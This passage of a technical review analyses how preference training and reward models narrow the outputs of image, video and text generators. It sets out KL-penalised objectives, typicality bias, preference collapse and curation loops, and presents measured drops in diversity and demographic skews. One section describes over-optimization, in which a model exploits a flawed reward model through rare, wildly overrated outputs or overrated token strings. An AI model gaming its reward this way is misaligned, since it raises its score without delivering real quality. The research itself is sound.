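Comparing reward models that learned from different raters can also help trace a leaning. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of pictures from two datasets in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In the data behind HPS v2, raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic users favoured women for 11 of 18. If ratings shape the judge, models trained on these datasets should lean in different directions, even though both started from CLIP. Cai and colleagues report that the reward models inherited and amplified the social leanings in their data. The leanings themselves are less certain, since a split of 11 to 7, as in Pick-a-Pic, could easily arise by chance.

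They also found that pictures of White people made up the largest share of raters' preferred images in both datasets, at 43% and 40%. This is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pictures raters chose from showed White people. If that share was also about 40%, raters had no preference for them. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that HPS and ImageReward generally rank pictures of White people highest, but this could have come from captions.

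### How long a starting model's leanings last

The best evidence on whether enough ratings can erase what a reward model brings from pretraining comes from text models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten text reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

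The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any reward training. To check that it did not come from the ratings, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two families narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 pairs, most of the difference between them on this measure disappeared. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after the same amount of training. Two reward models from other researchers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve abilities from the starting model.

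These experiments tested values expressed in single words, and nobody appears to have repeated them for typicality in pictures. The rankings in the HPS v2 training data yield about 645,000 pairs, plenty by the standard of the Llama and Gemma experiments. But a pair can weaken the link between "bird" and robins only if it shows different kinds of bird and the rater chooses the less typical one. Most pairs probably train a reward model to judge sharpness, lighting and distorted hands.

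Later training can correct some biases and leave others in place. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading text reward models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to favour stereotypes about gender and occupation. Across 24 models, those that scored higher on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37). They did not test the starting models, so it is unclear which stage of training produced the difference. An image reward model could similarly learn to score one kind of atypical picture fairly while still marking down another.

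For typical subjects, CLIPScore and PickScore have nearly identical failure rates, which suggests that most of the pull existed before training on ratings. This inference is rough, because the ratings could have made PickScore both better at details and more biased towards typical subjects, leaving its failure rate unchanged. Researchers could settle this by running ProtoBias, with reversed pairs added, on a reward model and on the specific matching model it started from. Any increase in $t$ would then be due to the ratings.

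If most of the pull comes from pretraining, recruiting raters without a typicality bias would not be enough to remove it. The raters would also have to compare many pairs such as a well-drawn penguin and a well-drawn robin for the prompt "a bird", and choose the penguin often enough to undo what the matching model learned from captions.

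## How training turns a small preference into a narrow output

A reward model can learn from raters or from captions to score robins slightly above penguins. This preference changes an image generator's pictures once a developer trains the generator to earn higher scores. How much the pictures change depends on both the strength of the preference and the training settings.

### The objective and its solution

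For a prompt $x$, preference training usually looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is an output, such as a picture, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces it. The first term is the average score $r$ of the model's outputs. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, calculated as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) states this objective for text models, and *Beyond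 the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states it for diffusion models and their relatives.

The first term does not reward variety. Suppose again that a picture of a robin scores 1.4 and a picture of a penguin 1.0. A model that draws each half the time averages 1.2, while one that draws only robins averages 1.4. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to maximizing average reward, which the divergence penalty merely opposes.

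The penalty for dropping rare things is also light. Suppose the reference model, when prompted with "a bird", draws a songbird 60% of the time, a duck 25%, an owl 10% and a penguin 5%. A new model that drew only songbirds would have a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, while one that drew only penguins would have a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0. At any $\beta$, the penalty for drawing only penguins is therefore about six times the penalty for drawing only songbirds.

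The best possible model has a simple formula. Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all outputs, and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Collecting the logarithms turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

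$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the score gap. If raters choose the robin 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the robin's odds by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by about 58, and at $\beta = 0.01$ by more than $10^{17}$.

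Developers differ widely in the $\beta$ they use. Xiao and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 1 on text models, while *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. Some developers instead adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target.

### What a typicality bias adds

The equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to text ratings adds a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to an answer's true usefulness. Putting that score into the formula for $\pi^*$ produces the factor $e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta}$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The equation's noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The result is

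$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and leaves the reference probabilities unchanged. Any positive bias raises $\gamma$ above 1, which makes likely outputs more likely and rare ones rarer.

If all the bird pictures are equally useful, only the power $\gamma$ changes their shares. At $\gamma = 2$, squaring the four shares gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their total of 0.435 gives the new percentages.

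| Bird | Reference model | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| songbird | 60% | 83% | 93% |
| duck | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| owl | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| penguin | 5% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

Someone who requested 200 birds from the reference model would get about ten penguins. At $\gamma = 2$ they would get about one, and at $\gamma = 3$ probably none. A weak bias can be enough to reach $\gamma = 2$, because $\alpha$ only has to equal $\beta$, and $\beta$ may be small.

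A more useful penguin picture could offset this. The reference model draws twelve songbirds for every penguin, and at $\gamma = 2$ the trained model draws 144. To bring the ratio back to twelve, the penguin's advantage in usefulness, $\Delta$, must satisfy $e^{\Delta/\beta} = 12$, so $\Delta$ is $\beta \log 12$, or about $2.5\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $\Delta$ is about 0.25, and raters without a typicality bias would choose the penguin 56% of the time. At $\gamma = 3$ the penguin would need an advantage of about $5\beta$.

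An advantage of $2.5\beta$ exactly cancels the songbird's typicality bonus at $\gamma = 2$, so the two pictures get the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal scores leave the reference odds unchanged, however strong the penalty is. Removing the typicality bias from ratings would therefore not make penguins more common than they were in the reference model. If captions taught the model to draw twelve songbirds for every penguin, unbiased training would preserve that ratio.

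For simplicity, the example assumes that raters favour whatever the reference model already draws most, so it wouldn't describe raters who favoured flamingos for their outline. It also applies the power to species, although the formula applies it to individual outputs, and this can make a large difference. Suppose the reference model spreads its songbirds evenly over 600 different pictures, each with a probability of 0.1%, and its penguins over five, each with a probability of 1%. Squaring the probability of each picture and adding up the results for each species gives only 1.2 songbirds per penguin, because each penguin picture is more likely than each songbird picture. The table is right if raters reward a familiar species, but not if they reward a probable picture.

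### Why the text estimate does not give a value for γ

Combining the estimate of 0.57 for $\alpha$ from the HelpSteer ratings with a developer's $\beta$ may not be reliable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this would give a $\gamma$ of 6.7, and almost all the output would be songbirds.

The main problem is that 0.57 is a weight on the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the much smaller weight on the whole answer's log-likelihood. For an answer of a hundred tokens, $\gamma$ falls from 6.7 to 1.06. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 would bring it back to 6.7. A bonus for average log-likelihood also doesn't raise every answer's probability to the same power, because the weight on the whole answer's log-likelihood is larger for shorter answers.

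Another obstacle is that developers often rescale scores before training on them, so the number weighed against $\beta$ is no longer the $\alpha$ fitted on the Bradley–Terry scale. In the method that Liu and colleagues build on, the program generates a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the pictures in a group differed only in species, a gap of 0.04 between robins and penguins would have the same effect on the reward part of training as a gap of 0.4. In practice the pictures also differ in quality, which makes the species gap a smaller part of the total.

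Finally, the estimate uses likelihoods from two large base models, but $\gamma$ depends on those of the developer's reference model, which has usually had some fine-tuning already. The formula shows that a typicality bias narrows a model and that a weaker penalty narrows it further, but it can't yet give the size of either effect for any real model.

### Narrowing under an accurate reward

Training can also narrow a model's output even when nobody prefers typical things for being typical. Xiao and colleagues consider a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first gets a slightly higher score, and a model trained without a penalty will give that answer every time. They call the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse".

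A penalty softens this but seldom yields a 51–49 split. The trained model's odds are the reference odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$, so they generally match the raters' odds only if the reference model is evenly split and $\beta$ is 1. Xiao and colleagues give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges 70–30 and a model whose split is 90–10. An evenly split reference model would produce that result at a $\beta$ of about 0.39, and a reference model already split 79–21 towards apples would produce it at a $\beta$ of 1.

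Reference models are often much more lopsided than that. When Xiao and colleagues took random pairs of answers from two text models, the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible, since a longer answer has a much lower total probability. Using a different measure of divergence doesn't remove the reference model's influence, and removing the reference model can be worse. In one of their experiments, a small model was trained with a penalty that only encouraged variety. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached 2,343, compared with about 7 for ordinary training, which suggests the output was gibberish.

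GX-Chen and colleagues go further and argue that common settings specify a narrow result from the start. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, a score gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Even with unlimited computing power and a perfect training program, a developer could still end up with one kind of output, because that is the correct solution to the problem as stated. Their paper's title overstates this result, though, because they also show that a suitable $\beta$ can leave several high-scoring outputs with substantial probability.

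Preference collapse favours whatever scores highest, whether or not it is typical. Suppose raters chose the penguin over the songbird 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor of 58 in the penguin's favour would outweigh the reference model's twelve-to-one ratio of songbirds to penguins, and the trained model would draw almost five penguins for every songbird. Preference collapse can therefore explain a songbird only if raters or a reward model lean at least slightly towards songbirds, or if the reference model rarely drew anything else.

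### When training overshoots its own solution

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to produce 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Because the two answers scored equally, the ideal solution would have kept the original model's odds between them. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model had been more likely to give.

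A solution that preserves the original odds can't explain the runs that settled on 2, so something in the training process must have added to the narrowing.

Liu and colleagues describe a process that could narrow what image models produce. Training programs estimate the reward and the penalty from the current model's outputs. If the model happens to draw slightly fewer penguins, these samples contain fewer of them and provide less information about how far their share has fallen. Once penguins stop appearing, the penalty still counts their loss in theory, but the program has no penguin pictures from which to raise their probability again. Small random shifts can therefore become permanent, even between outputs with equal scores.

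Liu and colleagues also work out what happens as $\beta$ approaches zero. If one picture has the highest score, the ideal model produces only that picture, so it loses all variety in pose, background and lighting as well as in species. Real training stops well before this limit, and a model may be unable to represent it exactly.

All of these results apply to one prompt at a time. For "a bird", a model can stop producing penguins and still satisfy the prompt with a songbird. For "a penguin", a songbird has low true usefulness, so the same training should keep the penguins unless the reward model scores the songbird higher. That would require a typicality bonus large enough to outweigh the mismatch with the prompt, or a judge that misses the mismatch. The formula for $\gamma$ therefore mainly explains narrow defaults, rather than cases where a model replaces the requested subject with a more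 typical one.

### Over-optimization of a flawed reward

Reward models also make mistakes, and training raises the probability of any output that the reward model overrates. Over-optimization occurs when further training keeps raising the score but lowers real quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments, quality started to fall once the trained model diverged too far from the reference model.

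Kwa and colleagues split the score into true usefulness and an error, and show that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error is heavy-tailed, very large overestimates are rare but not vanishingly rare. A model can then raise its average score without limit by producing wildly overrated outputs a tiny fraction of the time, while its divergence from the starting model stays close to zero. The penalty does not prevent this, and the resulting model is no more useful than the starting one. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, weakening the penalty makes the model more useful.

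The two text reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that one of these models overrated. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13, and most penalties for that divergence would far outweigh the gain. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to usefulness, so these results are only partly reassuring.

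A typicality bonus is a milder error that narrows a model's outputs without making them absurd. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so for text, or for shares of species, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ has an upper limit and can't produce the enormous overestimates of the heavy-tailed case.

Over-optimization can also narrow a model's output if exploiting one flaw in the reward model earns the highest scores, and the resulting pictures needn't be typical. For example, a reward model that overrates glossy lighting could lead to glossy pictures of everything, including things that the reference model rarely produced that way. A typicality bias of the kind that Zhang and colleagues describe instead favours what the reference model already produced most often. Such a bias is unlikely to be the main cause if the most common picture after training was rare before it.

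### When people's choices become training data

People can narrow what future models depict without rating anything for a developer. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users can ask for a larger version of one. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users enlarged this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when models are repeatedly trained on pictures that people chose. In each round, a model draws $K$ pictures, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the chosen pictures. The probability of picking a picture is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ measures how much people like it.

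When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies a picture's probability by $e^{r}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{tr}$, the same as in preference training with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of a 60–40 preference would therefore multiply the robin's odds by 58, as training at $\beta = 0.1$ does, even though nobody has built a reward model or chosen a $\beta$. When $K = 4$, the change is slower because a picture's probability can at most quadruple in one round.

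If the rounds continue forever, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. Robins and sparrows that tied for the top score would both survive, in their original proportions, and everything else would vanish. The theorem assumes that:

- scores have an upper limit, and the original model has some chance of producing outputs that reach it
- one fixed score governs everyone's choices, through the Bradley–Terry rule extended to $K$ options
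- each new model reproduces the distribution of chosen pictures perfectly
- the training data contain only pictures that people chose from the previous model's output.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since developers still have billions of older photographs. Mixing in real data or outputs from the reference model limits how rare a subject can become. If chosen pictures make up a sixth of the data in every round and the rest follows the original distribution, penguins can never fall below five sixths of their original 5%, or about 4.2%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score still rises in such a mixture. They also prove that the divergence from the original distribution stays bounded if chosen pictures make up less than $1/K$ of the data, where $K$ is the number of pictures people choose from. With four pictures, that limit is a quarter.

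One experiment ran the cycle on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. A program selected pictures by how confidently a classifier could label them, regardless of class. Over ten rounds of training only on selected pictures, the classes' shares of the output became increasingly unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal. The classifier's confidence is a reasonable proxy for how easy a picture is to recognize, so a preference for recognizable pictures could change which subjects appear even if nobody preferred any particular subject.

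Disagreement between people doesn't necessarily stop the collapse. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) added random differences in taste to each choice. Without other data, the model still converged to the outputs with the highest average appeal. A barely measurable preference could also determine which outputs remained, because a small change in scores could change the result.

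Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reached a more hopeful result by having one of two groups, each with its own consistent taste, make each choice. Both groups' favourites can survive, in roughly the proportion in which the groups choose, if the favourites don't overlap, other outputs keep becoming rarer, and people choose from a large pool. The match is looser if one group's scores also partly reward the other's favourites. Suppose songbird fans make 80% of the choices, and each group's scores boost the other group's birds at most a tenth as much as its own. The songbirds' share would then settle between 78% and 89%. Unlike in Zhao and colleagues' result, penguin fans here consistently want penguins, so they pick one out of the pool even after penguins have become rare.

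Users can pick a penguin only if they are shown one. Suppose a fifth of users always pick a penguin if they see one, and everyone else always picks another bird if they can. When penguins make up 5% of the model's pictures, a set of four includes at least one about 19% of the time, and the users who prefer penguins see only a fifth of those sets. The next model, trained on the chosen pictures, draws penguins 3.7% of the time, and their share keeps falling until they disappear. If users saw ten pictures instead of four, the share would rise until it reached about 17%.

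## Narrowing measured before and after preference training

The formulas predict that preference training will usually make common outputs more common. Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after preference training. Most comparisons of image models find less variety after training. But the trained models tend to converge on a glossy finish or one kind of face, which is not the same as converging on the most typical member of a category. On some attributes, they become more varied.

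### Putting a number on variety

The simplest measure is the chance that two outputs for the same prompt match. If a model's outputs fall into kinds with shares $p_i$, then

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad N = \frac{1}{C}$$

$C$ is the chance of a match, and $N$ is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same chance. The invented reference model that drew songbirds 60% of the time, ducks 25%, owls 10% and penguins 5% has a $C$ of 0.435 and an $N$ of about 2.3. At $\gamma = 2$, $C$ rises to 0.71 and $N$ falls to 1.4.

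Two generated pictures are almost never identical, so image researchers often use a graded version called the Vendi Score. A program turns each of $n$ pictures into a list of numbers and records how similar every pair is in a table $K$, where 1 means identical. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Eight identical pictures score 1, and eight pictures with nothing in common score 8.

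The score depends on which differences the program detects. Pictures of robins in eight different gardens might score higher than pictures of eight bird species on plain white backgrounds. Albuquerque and colleagues asked raters which of two models' pictures varied more in a named attribute, such as the colour of apples. Even with the best program they tried for turning pictures into numbers, the Vendi Score matched the raters' judgments only about 65% of the time, or 80% when the two models clearly differed.

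People need to know the attribute too, as the same researchers' small test with known answers showed. Some wrong answers were reasonable, because nobody could have known the intended attribute without being told. When it was colour, for example, four red fruits of different kinds counted as less varied than four apples of different colours.

Variety can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, such as drawing birds with three wings. For text, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excludes mistakes by measuring variety only among valid answers.

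### What a before-and-after comparison can isolate

If two versions of a model differ only in preference training, that stage must have caused any fall in variety. But the stage combines a reward model with a training method, a set of prompts and many extra training steps. To find out whether the reward matters, researchers have to change it and keep everything else fixed. Even then, the effect may not come from raters, because a reward model also has biases from captions. The strictest test of the raters' influence keeps the same pictures and changes only which one in each pair counts as preferred.

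The "before" model may also have had preference training already. Many image tests start from Flux.1 Dev, an openly available model from Black Forest Labs. Guo and colleagues think the company had probably already trained it towards attractive pictures. If so, these tests measure the effect of additional preference training and miss any earlier narrowing.

### Faces, styles, layouts and tones in Flux

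The most detailed comparison for images comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They use "preference mode collapse" for the case where a model learns to produce a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four attributes:

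- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition program measures how similar the faces are on average.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 styles of painting, such as Rococo. A program finds the real painting closest to each picture, estimates how much of a large collection the model's pictures would eventually match, and divides this by the figure for a separate set of real paintings.
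- **Layout.** The prompts ask for a number of objects, such as three boats on a white background. The score is higher when the objects are in different places each time.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for qualities such as dim light or muted colours. The score adds up the spread in brightness, contrast and saturation.

Chen and colleagues trained Flux Dev with three published methods, first using the reward model HPSv2.1 alone and then adding CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its prompt. Lower numbers mean more variety for faces, and higher numbers mean more variety for the other three attributes.

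| Training method and reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (Flux Dev) | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
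| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO narrowed the model on all four attributes. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by three quarters and tone variety by more than half. When 20 human evaluators chose which of five models best delivered the requested range of tones, they picked Flux Dev 26.7% of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10.3% and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7%.

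The two narrowed models also followed prompts less well. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and colour, Flux Dev scored 0.663 and the two trained versions about 0.52. Their HPSv2.1 scores rose from 0.310 to more than 0.36 while their GenEval scores fell, which is the pattern expected from over-optimization.

SRPO looks like a counterexample, because the version trained on HPSv2.1 alone was more varied than Flux Dev on every attribute except tone. However, its HPSv2.1 score fell to 0.296, so the training had not made the model better at earning the reward. It also ran for only 20 steps, the number its developers recommend, while the other two methods ran for 300. SRPO therefore says little about whether a model can score much higher on HPSv2.1 and stay varied. (A fourth method, which Chen and colleagues designed to correct the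 reward, did raise the score without narrowing the model on any of the four attributes.)

Adding CLIP to the reward tripled Flow-GRPO's style coverage compared with HPSv2.1 alone and made its faces about as varied as those of Flux Dev. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP leans less towards a conventionally attractive finish. But DanceGRPO's style coverage fell a little further with CLIP added, and both methods still left tone and layout less varied than in the original model.

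These drops may be larger or smaller in other training runs. Flow-GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and Chen and colleagues note that its strength has to be tuned by trial and error. They tested one configuration, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more variety.

Three of DivGenBench's four measures compare pictures from prompts that explicitly ask for different things, and only the layout score comes from repeating the same prompt. A low score for tone therefore means that the model ignored requests for dim or muted pictures, which is closer to a typical substitution than to a narrow default. DivGenBench doesn't ask for "a bird" and count the species depicted, so it can't show whether preference training removes penguins from those pictures.

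The narrowing was also mostly towards a particular visual style. Chen and colleagues describe smooth, glossy and overexposed pictures, including an oily, over-rendered one for a prompt that asked for minimalism. Style coverage was already low before the extra training, at 0.179 on a scale where 1 would match a set of real paintings, so something other than this experiment's training had limited the original model's styles.

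### Requests for pictures that look wrong

Guo and colleagues also used their rewritten captions to test whether image generators follow requests for unconventional pictures, such as dim or blurry ones. Each generator made one picture from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten caption, and a vision-language model again judged which picture better matched the rewritten caption.

One of the generators was DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev that ByteDance trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, its picture for the unusual request fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did. It succeeded significantly less often than Flux Dev on the same captions.

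The researchers also scored the pictures with HPSv3, a reward model that strongly favours conventionally polished pictures. When a user asked for a dim and blurry picture, a high score suggests that the generator didn't draw one, because such a picture should score low.

| Generator | HPSv3 score for the unusual request | Drop from the ordinary picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flux Dev | 9.1 | 3.2 |
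| DanceFlux | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| the same, trained on PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| the same, trained on GenEval | 6.6 | 4.9 |

The bottom three rows are the most informative, because the two trained versions of Stable Diffusion share a starting model and a training method, Flow-GRPO. PickScore was trained on people's choices, while the GenEval reward comes from a program that checks objects, without raters. Training on PickScore roughly halved the drop, and training on GenEval hardly changed it. Extra training alone therefore doesn't make a generator less likely to follow unusual requests. The difference seems to come from the reward, unless the two runs also differed in length or penalty strength.

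Still, the PickScore version did not fail significantly more often than the original when the vision-language model judged which picture fitted better (p = 0.57). Even a small advantage counted as a success in that test. The PickScore version probably moved in the requested direction, but not as far as the original did.

The comparison between Stable Diffusion XL and Playground 2.5, a model in the same family tuned for attractive pictures, is harder to interpret. Playground scored higher on the unusual requests, at 7.1 compared with 4.4, but both models scored just over 4 points lower on these than on the ordinary picture. Playground's pictures score higher in general, so its high score on the unusual requests is weak evidence that it ignored them, although it did succeed at them less often.

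Preference training for a more particular taste may do less harm. Flux Krea's developers started from a rawer version of Flux and trained it to match their own taste and avoid an artificial look. It followed unusual requests better than any other Flux model in the test, with a drop of 4.4 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may have had lighter preference training, or that training on a specific taste may restrict unusual pictures less than training on an average of everyone's. They did not test the raw model it came from, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

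The best performer was Nano Banana, a closed model that Google released in 2025, whose scores fell by 9.4 points on unusual requests. Albuquerque and colleagues found that two newer generators, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, were at least as varied as the three others they tested. Finished image models have not simply become narrower over time. But neither study compares these models with earlier stages of their own training, and neither covers a model released in 2026, so the effect of preference training on current image models is unknown.

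### Who appears in generated videos

A study of video provides the clearest evidence that preference data can change what a model depicts by default. Cai and colleagues trained separate copies of one video model with different reward models, then prompted each copy for a person doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading. Each prompt named one of seven ethnic groups but not the person's gender. Three vision-language models labelled the person in each video as a man or a woman, and their labels agreed closely with those of human checkers.

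Cai and colleagues also measured each reward model's own leaning by having it score pictures of men and women doing the same thing. The leaning is the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations. The paper's gender scores for the videos convert to the following percentages.

| Reward used in training | Reward model's leaning | Videos showing men |
| --- | --- | --- |
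| none | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 towards men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 towards women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 towards women | 69% |
| labels that always prefer men | 1.53 towards men | 98% |
| labels that always prefer women | 0.74 towards women | 65% |

The first three reward models all started from CLIP, but they moved the video model in different directions. HPSv2.0 made an already narrow default narrower, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore brought the gender split closer to even. HPSv2.1 raised the effective number of genders, $N$, from about 1.2 to 1.9. But HPSv2.1 also made Flux's faces, styles and tones less varied, so a reward can widen one attribute while narrowing others.

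The last two rows isolate the effect of the choices. Cai and colleagues assembled 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each with one of a man and one of a woman, matched for activity and ethnicity. They trained one reward model with the man always labeled as preferred and another with the woman always labeled as preferred. The pictures, starting model and training method were the same, so only the labels can explain the gap between 98% and 65%. Each set of labels changed the odds of a man rather than a woman by a factor of about five, in opposite directions.

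Real raters are never this consistent, so the experiment shows what preference data can do but doesn't measure the effect of ordinary ratings. It also shows that an old default can persist, since about two thirds of the videos still showed men even when every label favoured women.

The size of a reward model's leaning did not reliably predict its effect on the videos. HPSv2.1 leaned only slightly towards women but shifted the videos more than the reward model trained to prefer women every time. CLIP leaned 0.07 towards women before any training on ratings, so raters can't be responsible for much of the leaning in HPSv2.1 or PickScore. HPSv2.1 may reward a feature that tends to appear with women in the video model's output, such as a smoother finish, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

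Ethnicity changed less overall, but the rarest groups were affected most. For prompts that mentioned neither gender nor ethnicity, the reported scores imply that White people appeared in 374 of 420 videos before preference training, compared with 364 after training with HPSv2.0, 390 with HPSv2.1 and 371 with PickScore. Black or East Asian people appeared in twelve videos before training, in none after training with either version of HPS, and in ten after training with PickScore. Three other videos from the PickScore-trained model showed Latino people, who had not appeared before.

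Twelve videos is a small number, and some of the labels may be wrong because the programs agreed with people less often on ethnicity than on gender. Even so, the counts illustrate how rare groups can disappear without much change in the main figure. With HPSv2.0, the share of White people fell slightly while two other groups disappeared.

Preference training also made people's appearance steadier within each video. The share of videos in which the labelled gender never changed between frames rose from 88.5% to 98.3% with HPSv2.0. This improves quality, but comparing individual frames would make it look like a loss of variety.

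The same design would work for typicality. Researchers could pair pictures of robins and penguins, label the robin as preferred in one dataset and the penguin in the other, and count how many of each bird the trained models draw. Training a third model on real raters' choices would show how far ordinary ratings shift the output toward either bird.

### Where text models lose variety

Developers sometimes publish versions of a text model from each stage of training. Researchers can compare these versions to see when variety falls, but the stage differs between models.

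Skobelev and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which preference training reduced the variety of summaries, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference for a model trained to follow general instructions. Skobelev and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues that followed several families of models through training. Variety fell most during fine-tuning on examples in some families and during preference training in others.

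Other evidence links the narrowing more firmly to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. That test consists mostly of factual questions, for which agreeing on one answer may be an improvement.

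A finished text model that lacks variety may have lost it during fine-tuning, before preference training began. Comparing the finished model with the pretrained one measures the combined effect of both stages, so a fair test of the effect of ratings has to use the fine-tuned model as its baseline.

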